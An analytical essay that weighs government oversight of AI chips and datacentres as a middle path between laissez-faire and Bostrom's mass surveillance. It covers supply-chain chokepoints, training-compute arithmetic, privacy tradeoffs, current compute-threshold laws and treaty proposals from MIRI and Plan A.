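# Compute chokepoints as a middle path between laissez-faire and mass surveillance

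## The problem and the argument for overseeing hardware

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised chips, which a handful of companies make and which mostly sit in large datacentres. Some researchers and policy writers want governments to oversee this hardware, and the biggest projects that run on it, to prevent an AI catastrophe. They present this as a middle path between laissez-faire, under which anyone may build any AI system they can afford, and mass surveillance, the routine recording of people's activities whether or not they are suspected of anything.

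Few people openly favour mass surveillance, but there is a serious argument for it. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and much of the case for overseeing hardware is an attempt to avoid his conclusion.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks that only luck has kept them from drawing a black one.

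Bostrom's main illustration starts from the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, a scenario he calls "easy nukes," and follows the US government through its options. It could ban nuclear physics, but the ban would set idle physicists guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the secret on their own. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but these are everywhere, and some people would hide them. In the version he calls optimistic, the story ends with abandoned cities, paid informants and police raids on private homes.

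The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. There is also no dependable mechanism for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

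Bostrom then arrives at surveillance by eliminating the alternatives. Halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives achieves little, since even one willing person may be enough to cause devastation. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing user or many thousands. If every order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of willing users would prevent devastation in few cases. Punishment does not deter people who are ready to die. Restricting materials works only when they are scarce, so it would fail against a weapon made from glass and batteries.

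If anyone could make a weapon, the remaining option is to catch people while they prepare to use it. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feed in real time and passes suspicious scenes to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The system would have to be in place beforehand, because there might be only hours or days of warning before a disaster.

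Bostrom claims only a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and its strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is. Critics often mistake this for a recommendation. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that despots could use surveillance to shield themselves from rebellion, that a majority could use it to force its views on everyone, and that even a system on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism".

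### Replies to Bostrom

One reply is that hardly anybody wants a global catastrophe. Terrorists usually have political aims, so governments can bargain with them, and cults that seek destruction for its own sake are small and rarely competent. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from causing a global catastrophe, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. But these people are a threat only if they can get the means. Bostrom himself notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear weapons, and that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one.

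In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else, and he warns that extreme cases make bad law. It is fair to ask for such data from anyone who claims that technology is growing steadily more dangerous, but the objection has less force against the concern that a sudden discovery could be dangerous. Data on earlier explosives, for example, would not have shown Admiral William Leahy that the atomic bomb would work. The physicist Michael Nielsen recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off.

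A more damaging reply is that total surveillance would itself be a catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies that definition to AI-powered surveillance: a repressive regime that became permanent would qualify even if nobody died. Those who ran the system would be a single point of failure, with strong incentives to extend its use from preventing mass murder to policing ordinary crime and then dissent. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppression creates the people whom surveillance is supposed to catch. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whom the Cultural Revolution turns against humanity, so his argument is better read as a hypothesis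 about radicalisation than as evidence for it.

Other critics would rather spend the effort on protection, such as better vaccines against engineered diseases. Bostrom's definition of the problem rules this out as a solution, because a technology counts as a black ball only if it devastates civilisation by default. The disagreement is therefore about whether any such technology could exist. Nielsen calls the view that this is extremely unlikely the "Friendly World Hypothesis". He still takes Bostrom's fear seriously, but he is very reluctant to accept the remedy. He wonders whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with strong guarantees of liberty built in, but he does not yet have a design.

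Bostrom also considers narrower measures. For biology, he suggests background checks in some laboratories, tighter customer checks by suppliers, and a small number of closely monitored firms that make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. But he cautions that such protection "covers only special subsets of scenarios, and might be temporary". Supporters of hardware oversight are betting that dangerous AI falls within one of those subsets, as real nuclear weapons do. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, the leading American bomb designer of his day, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium. The obstacle is getting plutonium, because nobody knows an easy way to make it and governments control its distribution.

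### How AI uses computing

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, and also the hardware that supplies it. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a decimal number, such as a multiplication. In a *training run*, a developer produces a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) on large amounts of data, usually on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The size of a run is the total number of FLOP it uses, written as a power of ten such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it, and it happens every time anybody uses the model, whereas the training run happens only once.

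An *AI chip* is a processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. The term excludes the chips in phones and laptops. *Datacentres* are buildings that house many AI chips and supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. A *compute chokepoint* is a stage in the making, sale or use of this hardware that only a few organisations handle, which makes oversight possible there.

*Rogue AI* here means a system that pursues harmful ends outside anyone's control, or one that somebody builds or uses to do mass harm. Bostrom's typology separates two situations. If anyone could build such a system at home, AI would resemble "easy nukes", and the threat would come from the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. While only a few firms and states can build it, the danger comes from their incentives. In Bostrom's example of a race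 to superintelligence, the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. Watching private citizens does little about such a race, which calls for a check on the developers and an agreement between their governments that each side can verify.

### Three answers and what they cost ordinary people

Under laissez-faire, nobody needs a licence, and people may use or modify any model they can get. They bear the risk but have no say in how large it becomes. They are also still watched, because companies already monitor their users. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a blogger's defence of chip controls, cites a gunman who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned his ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had reportedly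 debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders had decided against it.

In Bostrom's sketch of universal surveillance, people may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. The authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. This would expose someone building a dangerous AI at home, but it would also expose everyone else.

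Hardware oversight puts the duties on companies. In the version that Astral Codex Ten defends, chip factories, large buyers and datacentres register with the government and admit inspectors, and buyers need permission to resell. An H100 costs about $40,000, so hardly any household owns one, and people would not need a licence for their phones and laptops. The effects on them would be indirect. AI chips would become more expensive, by a few per cent on the blog's admittedly rough guess. Some versions also forbid companies to train new open-weight models, whose parameters are public so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. This would reduce people's freedom, but it would not require anyone to search private computers.

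### The argument in five premises

The case for hardware oversight is a chain, and all of these links have to hold:

1. Building the most dangerous AI takes computing on a scale that few can assemble.
2. Governments can find, count and withhold such concentrations of computing.
3. They can oversee them without recording what private individuals do.
4. All this stays true long enough for defences to be ready.
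5. The power it gives the overseers is tolerable.

The claim about scale would be false if somebody built a comparably dangerous system on a modest cluster, or on many ordinary machines linked over the internet. Nobody has done this for the most capable models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run on linked machines has reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a US-China deal on AI chips, estimates that one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. Both figures concern the most capable models, so they would offer no reassurance if a much smaller model turned out to be enough for mass harm.

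A large datacentre that ran for months without any government noticing would refute the claim that governments can find and withhold the hardware. So would smuggling on a scale that could supply such a datacentre, or a state outside the agreement openly making enough good chips of its own. Catching small leaks is less important, since a few stray chips cannot carry out a training run that needs thousands.

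The privacy claim would fail if inspectors needed to know what individual users ask a model to do. This is more likely if the harm comes from using a model than from training it. Astral Codex Ten compares chip controls with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection without anyone calling it a police state. The comparison works well for the upper part of the supply chain, but at the bottom, pharmacies enter each customer in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Hardware oversight is less intrusive only if its records follow chips to the datacentre and do not cover what individual users do with them.

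The scheme's weakest point is probably how long it can last. Bostrom notes that a black ball may at first need specialised equipment, and that careful screening in those early years could allow time to prepare something more lasting. That time would be worthless if small groups could carry out dangerous training before the protections were ready, or if a dangerous model's parameters leaked in the meantime. As costs fall, regulators could lower the size at which their rules apply, but each reduction would bring in smaller firms, then universities, and eventually equipment owned by individuals, which would gradually use up the scheme's privacy advantage.

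The claim that the overseers' power is tolerable is partly a matter of judgement, and no single observation could refute it. It would be hard to defend, though, if officials used their control of chips to cripple political opponents or favour particular companies, and no court, legislature or rival state could stop them. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts meant to spread it. The same post argues that an unregulated race may also end with one company or government in control. Oversight should therefore be judged by whether it leaves power more concentrated than the race would have, which depends on how a particular scheme separates the authority to inspect a datacentre from the authority to shut it down.

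## Why large-scale computing can be found, counted and withheld

The argument's first two premises are that the most dangerous AI takes a great deal of computing, and that governments can find and withhold that computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for both. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues admit in their summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that this gives readers reason to suspect a bias towards AI developers.

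The compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The computing speed that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more on chips. They spent more because larger training runs produced better models. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, under which a model's errors on its training task fall predictably as developers add compute. The laws are worse at predicting individual skills, some of which have appeared suddenly. A regulator can therefore use the size of a training run to estimate roughly how capable a model will be, but not to determine what it will be able to do.

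### Hardware compared with data and algorithms

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that it comes from a concentrated supply chain.

Large-scale computing is detectable because a leading model needs thousands of chips in one place, along with a large power supply, heavy cooling and building permits. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers at the non-profit institute Epoch AI already look for chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images and infer from them how much power a site can use. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that a Huawei datacentre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. These estimates are rough, and *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 the institute raised its figure for one OpenAI site in Texas from 421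 to 618 megawatts (MW) in a single revision. Finding a building also does not reveal what runs inside it, and Sastry and colleagues point out that most large datacentres house ordinary servers. An operator might also hide a datacentre underground or inside a factory, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold, because anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it at almost no cost, even after the original host takes it down. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. An operator who notices intruders in a datacentre can remove them, but thieves keep any code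 they have stolen.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Nobody can measure a research team's talent this way. The table shows how Sastry and colleagues rate each input to AI development, and the finished model, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
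| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The bottom row shows why supporters want to act before or during training. A finished model is a file, and running a single copy takes far less hardware than training it.

### From lithography machines to datacentres

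Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The most advanced chips depend on machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues identified only one manufacturer, the Dutch company ASML. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer could not catch up quickly. Some analysts think older equipment could also produce high-end chips, but much less efficiently.

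TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips for the companies that design them. Its share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC to have 44 per cent of a wider market that includes firms making chips of their own design. Neither figure covers only the advanced chips that matter for AI, where TSMC did about 90 per cent of contract work in 2020. TSMC's technical lead may be shrinking, since TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released chips of the new 2-nanometre generation before TSMC did. However, those were processors for laptops and phones, and three manufacturers would still be few enough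 to oversee.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to each AI processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate HBM production. According to Kim's *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said in June 2026 that all three had qualified to supply the newest generation. The same report puts Micron's share of the HBM market in the mid-teens. SK hynix has the largest share, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026).

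CXMT is a Chinese maker of DRAM, the class of memory that includes HBM. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 7 to 9 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the big three together held 88 per cent. Analysts are waiting to see how much of the money from CXMT's stock-market listing goes into HBM. If the company succeeds there, China will depend less on suppliers in countries allied with the United States.

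Chip design is more competitive than it was. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for datacentre graphics chips, the type of processor that most AI developers used, at more than 90 per cent. A broader measure, which includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, counts computing power in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated computing speed. By that measure Nvidia supplied about 65.5 per cent of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Google, in second place, supplied about a third as much, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Such counts are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Competition among designers does little to weaken control further up the supply chain, because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which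 supplies Google's chips, all rely on advanced chip manufacturing, which TSMC dominates.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, on Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute and rent from cloud companies. A government could therefore observe much of what the leading developers do through the cloud companies they rent from.

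Concentration makes control possible and determines who has it. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States each host an essential stage of chip production, so none can run a complete system without the others, though the United States has the most influence over the rest.

### Seeing, steering and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways for governments to use this position. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing advanced AI. Governments can estimate this from public evidence, require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs, or keep an international register of AI chips. The second is allocation, which means influencing who gets compute. A government could subsidise chips for universities or for research on defences against AI misuse. More ambitiously, a group of governments could buy a large reserve of compute and release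 or withhold it to change the pace of AI progress.

Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. A simple version cuts off access to computing power for a company that breaks the rules. More speculative versions include chips that can connect at high speed to only a limited number of others, and a cryptographic "start switch" for risky training runs that several parties must approve, similar to the codes that lock nuclear weapons. In 2024 nobody made chips with this connection limit. The authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable.

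Visibility is the easiest of the three, because a government can count chips without permission to use them. Enforcement is harder because whoever possesses a chip can exclude others from using it. A government's power to withhold chips is therefore strongest at the moment of sale. After delivery, it has to rely on the owner's cooperation, the courts, or a hardware function, and none of these may work on smuggled chips.

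### A training run of 10^26 FLOP

Some simple arithmetic shows how large "large-scale" is. Several legal thresholds use 10^26 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a run achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips that the run needs is then:

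10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000

Pilz and Heim (2023) calculate in *Compute at Scale* that a server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.3 kW per chip. At 1.4 kW per chip, which allows for some cooling and networking, a cluster of about 32,000 chips needs about 45 megawatts (MW). Less efficient cooling would take it above 50 MW. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.3 billion.

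The result fits what outsiders know about real runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a leak suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. One H100 does the work of about three A100s, so that cluster was equivalent to roughly a quarter of the one in the example. The same article quotes an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. The formula gives 320,000 chips over 90 days, or 200,000 over about 145 days. A developer can therefore use a smaller and less conspicuous cluster by training for longer. Doubling the example run to 180 days would halve the cluster to 16,000 chips and about 22 MW.

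None of these clusters is big by 2026 standards. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest AI datacentre, with 1,246 MW of power for its computing hardware and the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s. That is 46 times the cluster in the example, enough in theory to finish the run in two days. According to Epoch AI, the record was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and has doubled about every seven months since. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied 40 per cent of the largest datacentre in August 2024 and would occupy about 2 per cent today.

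This weakens the claim about detectability more than supporters usually admit. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 datacentres of more than 10 MW, few of which housed large AI clusters. A 45 MW site would not stand out among them. Epoch AI warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that datacentres under 100 MW are harder to find. At this size inspectors would need sales records and reports from cloud companies, with satellites as a supplement. The biggest runs would be easier to detect. The largest publicly known run, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, and by the same arithmetic it would take 160,000 chips and 225 MW over 90 days.

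Each of the five leading developers could assemble 32,000 chips many times over. At the end of 2025 they were using between 615,000 H100-equivalents (SpaceXAI) and 1.7 million (OpenAI), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent, which implies a world total of 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. If the five biggest owners hold 71 per cent of that total, the rest would still be enough for at least a hundred 32,000-chip clusters, although it is split among many owners and much of it lacks the fast connections that a single run requires.

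The first model estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Since a developer may train several of these models, the number of organisations able to train them is probably in the tens at most. *Trends* also finds that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest grows much less, with about 15 released each year. A limit that rises with the frontier would keep the regulated group small, whereas a limit fixed at 10^26 FLOP would cover more developers every year.

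### The objection that AI chips are general-purpose

Supporters sometimes compare AI chips to uranium, which governments have long monitored. Critics reply that large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity has many uses, but inspectors can track the uranium without needing to know who uses the electricity or what for. AI chips are general-purpose, so the same chip can run a climate simulation, run a chatbot or train a dangerous model.

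The critics also argue that somebody has to inspect computing work in order to permit the harmless uses and stop the dangerous ones. They know of no technique that identifies only the excessively risky uses and keeps the rest private, so strict control of the chip supply would intrude on every person and industry that relies on the chips. It would also give great power to whoever ran it. A critic can still accept export restrictions and checks on large customers while thinking that the dangers grow as controls become stricter.

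Sastry and colleagues answer that governments should exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from the scheme. Heim and colleagues add that customer checks need apply only to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud capacity, so they would hardly affect consumers. This is a good answer as far as ownership goes, because nobody acquires 32,000 H100s by accident and inspectors can tell such a cluster from a room full of gaming computers.

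However, the objection is also about users, and a few chip owners can serve very many people. OpenAI serves about a billion, which took roughly half of its compute in 2025. So the small class of industrial chips includes machines that handle those people's private questions.

How much inspectors need to see depends on the kind of rule. Officials can enforce a limit on the size of training runs by counting chips and hours. They may not need to see content to tell training from inference either, because clusters that serve customers have constant internet traffic, while training clusters usually read data stored on site. But two training runs of the same size can look alike from outside even if one model is for forecasting weather and the other for designing pathogens. Enforcing a rule about purpose would therefore require inspectors to look inside, as the critics say.

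Small specialised models are the hardest case. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, which by the arithmetic above is about 32 H100s running for 90 days. Catching harmful models of this size would mean examining university laboratories and many innocent projects, and the critics' objection is decisive against any scheme that attempts it.

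This objection is much weaker against a limit on the very largest runs. Such a limit would also stop or delay some harmless projects, which is a real drawback, but it would affect only companies that can spend a billion dollars on chips, and officials could impose it without reading anyone's messages.

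## What each kind of compute oversight records, and about whom

The third premise of the argument is that governments can oversee large-scale computing without recording what private individuals do. Its truth depends on the measure, because compute oversight could mean anything from counting chips at a factory gate to reading people's conversations with a chatbot. Four questions help to tell the measures apart:

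- Whose activity do the overseers record, a company's or a private person's?
- Do they see content, such as messages and code, or only quantities, such as chips and hours?
- Does the record lead to a named person?
- How many people does it cover?

A measure amounts to mass surveillance when it records by name what private individuals do, for a large part of the population. The table applies the questions to seven measures, from the factory to the home.

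| Measure | Whose activity | Content or quantity | Named person | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection | Chipmakers | Quantity: chips made and shipped | No | A few companies |
| Chip registry | Owners and resellers of AI chips | Quantity: type, number and location of chips | Rarely, since most owners are companies | Depends on the smallest cluster that owners must register |
| Reporting of training runs | AI developers | Mostly quantity, sometimes safety-test results | No | Tens of developers at 10^26 FLOP |
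| Cloud customer checks | Buyers of large amounts of computing | Identity and quantity | Sometimes | Depends on the size of purchase that triggers a check |
| Classification of workloads | Datacentre operators and their customers | The type of work, and sometimes code or data | Sometimes, through a customer account | Few operators, but possibly millions of users behind them |
| Logging of model use | Users | Content | Usually | About a billion at the largest provider |
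| Licences for home computers | Owners of ordinary computers | Ownership, and use if officials enforce the licence | Yes | Most households |

### Where the line falls

Factory inspections, chip registries and reports of training runs are acceptable forms of oversight. An inspector who counts the chips leaving a factory learns nothing about the people who will use them. Some employees' names will appear on the forms, as directors' names appear in company accounts, but only because of their jobs.

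Logging of model use is on the other side by all four questions, although it is not strictly a form of hardware oversight.

Licensing home computers could stop people from training dangerous AI at home only if somebody checked what the computers were doing, which would be surveillance. A licence that recorded only who owned each computer would achieve little, though it could be as limited as car registration, which also links named people to machines and covers most adults. Few people call car registration mass surveillance, because the register does not record where anybody drives.

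Cloud customer checks are among the hard cases in the middle of the table, because whom they cover depends on where the government sets the threshold. Sastry and colleagues calculate that renting the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at least $100 million, which no private person, university laboratory or start-up would spend. A threshold of a few thousand dollars would bring students under the checks.

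Classifying workloads means working out what a group of chips is doing. Operators already know how many chip-hours each customer uses, because they bill for them, and low usage is enough to rule out a very large training run. Observing a chip directly gives limited information, because it handles only very basic instructions. Sastry and colleagues warn that naive monitoring of workloads could be disastrous for privacy. Workload classification is therefore acceptable if it only distinguishes training from inference, but not if inspectors routinely read code and data to learn a job's purpose.

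### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five principles to keep compute oversight within acceptable limits. The most important is to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing. They estimate that datacentre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule covering only these chips would leave nearly all computing alone.

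Their second principle is to collect as little information as possible and restrict who can see it. This matters even for records about companies, because spies would want a regulator's files on the most advanced models. They would also reserve advance controls for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards, and have regulators review every threshold at least once a year. The last principle is to write limits into law, including on what officials may ask for, and to provide for judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reports.

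These principles can conflict, because a yearly review that lowers a threshold extends oversight to the small users the first principle is meant to protect. Sastry and colleagues accept that consumer hardware and AI hardware may become harder to separate, and that governments would then have to rely more on other tools.

### Thresholds in law

Current laws that use compute thresholds are near the top of the table. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days by the previous section's arithmetic. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

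California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The Californian law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Every developer above the threshold must publish a basic report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register, publish a safety framework and regularly send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state.

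According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An incident report might mention a user who misused a model, but developers would write one only after something had gone wrong. Neither state requires developers to hand over ordinary conversations, and a business that merely buys an AI application is not regulated as a developer.

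President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, to share the results of safety tests, and to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 FLOP a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The order was broader for models trained on biological sequence data, where the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. That threshold could have covered university laboratories, but they would have reported on their own models, not on private individuals.

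### MIRI's draft agreement

Treaty proposals go much further than these laws. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, published one of the strictest in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

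The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one hundredth of California's threshold and slightly below the level of the leading models of August 2025. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and data. The draft's legal text also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, but its commentary describes the rule as "reporting but not approval", which would be a much lighter burden for a small laboratory.

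The lower limit is also modest. On the draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues quote for renting an H100, the run would cost about $16,000. Many university groups can afford that. Their training data may contain health records or other personal information about people who have nothing to do with AI. To protect this data, Scher and colleagues would have staff examine it under supervision, with a log of each access and a ban on taking copies away. The record of who trained what would be about organisations, but inspectors would still see information about private individuals.

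The hardware rules are easier to reconcile with privacy. Any connected group of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility, and governments would record the chips' location, type and number and update the record every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips, although some would have to move them to a larger datacentre and use them remotely.

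Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. They could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether it matched the declaration. They could also require slow connections between the chips. In 2025 training needed much faster connections than inference, so a datacentre with slow connections could serve users but not train a large model. Nobody would need to read the users' messages to enforce this limit.

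### Restrictions on researchers

MIRI's proposal would also restrict people directly, and careful design of the hardware rules would not change that. The draft would control or ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would do the same for research into training outside monitored sites, new approaches beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

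To verify this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations, and monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". This would apply to people who had worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas, even if nobody suspected them of breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

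Judged by the four questions, this is surveillance of named individuals and what they do. It falls short of mass surveillance only because it covers few people. As a precedent for the tracking, the draft cites a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. The centre did this by offering them jobs, so it is better evidence for paying researchers to avoid dangerous work than for tracking where they go.

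Scher and colleagues say they are not enthusiastic about these restrictions. They include them because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability, so a limit on hardware alone would weaken each year. If they are right, hardware oversight can avoid watching individuals only for a limited time, and its supporters would eventually have to choose between losing control and restricting research.

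Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research, since companies would have to publish the methods behind their models. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, called this a fatal weakness. He thought an efficient enough algorithm could make modest hardware dangerous, and wanted penalties for sharing advances in machine learning. Someone defending the plan replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy might not stabilise a treaty either, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other knowing.

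### Plan A's rules for chips

Plan A would regulate AI chips at every stage from the factory to the datacentre. Companies would have to register and admit inspectors, and the United States and China would each send auditors to the other's sites. Datacentres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually the chips would contain cryptographic software that let either government halt them. If that software was not ready in time, the two governments would use cruder off switches.

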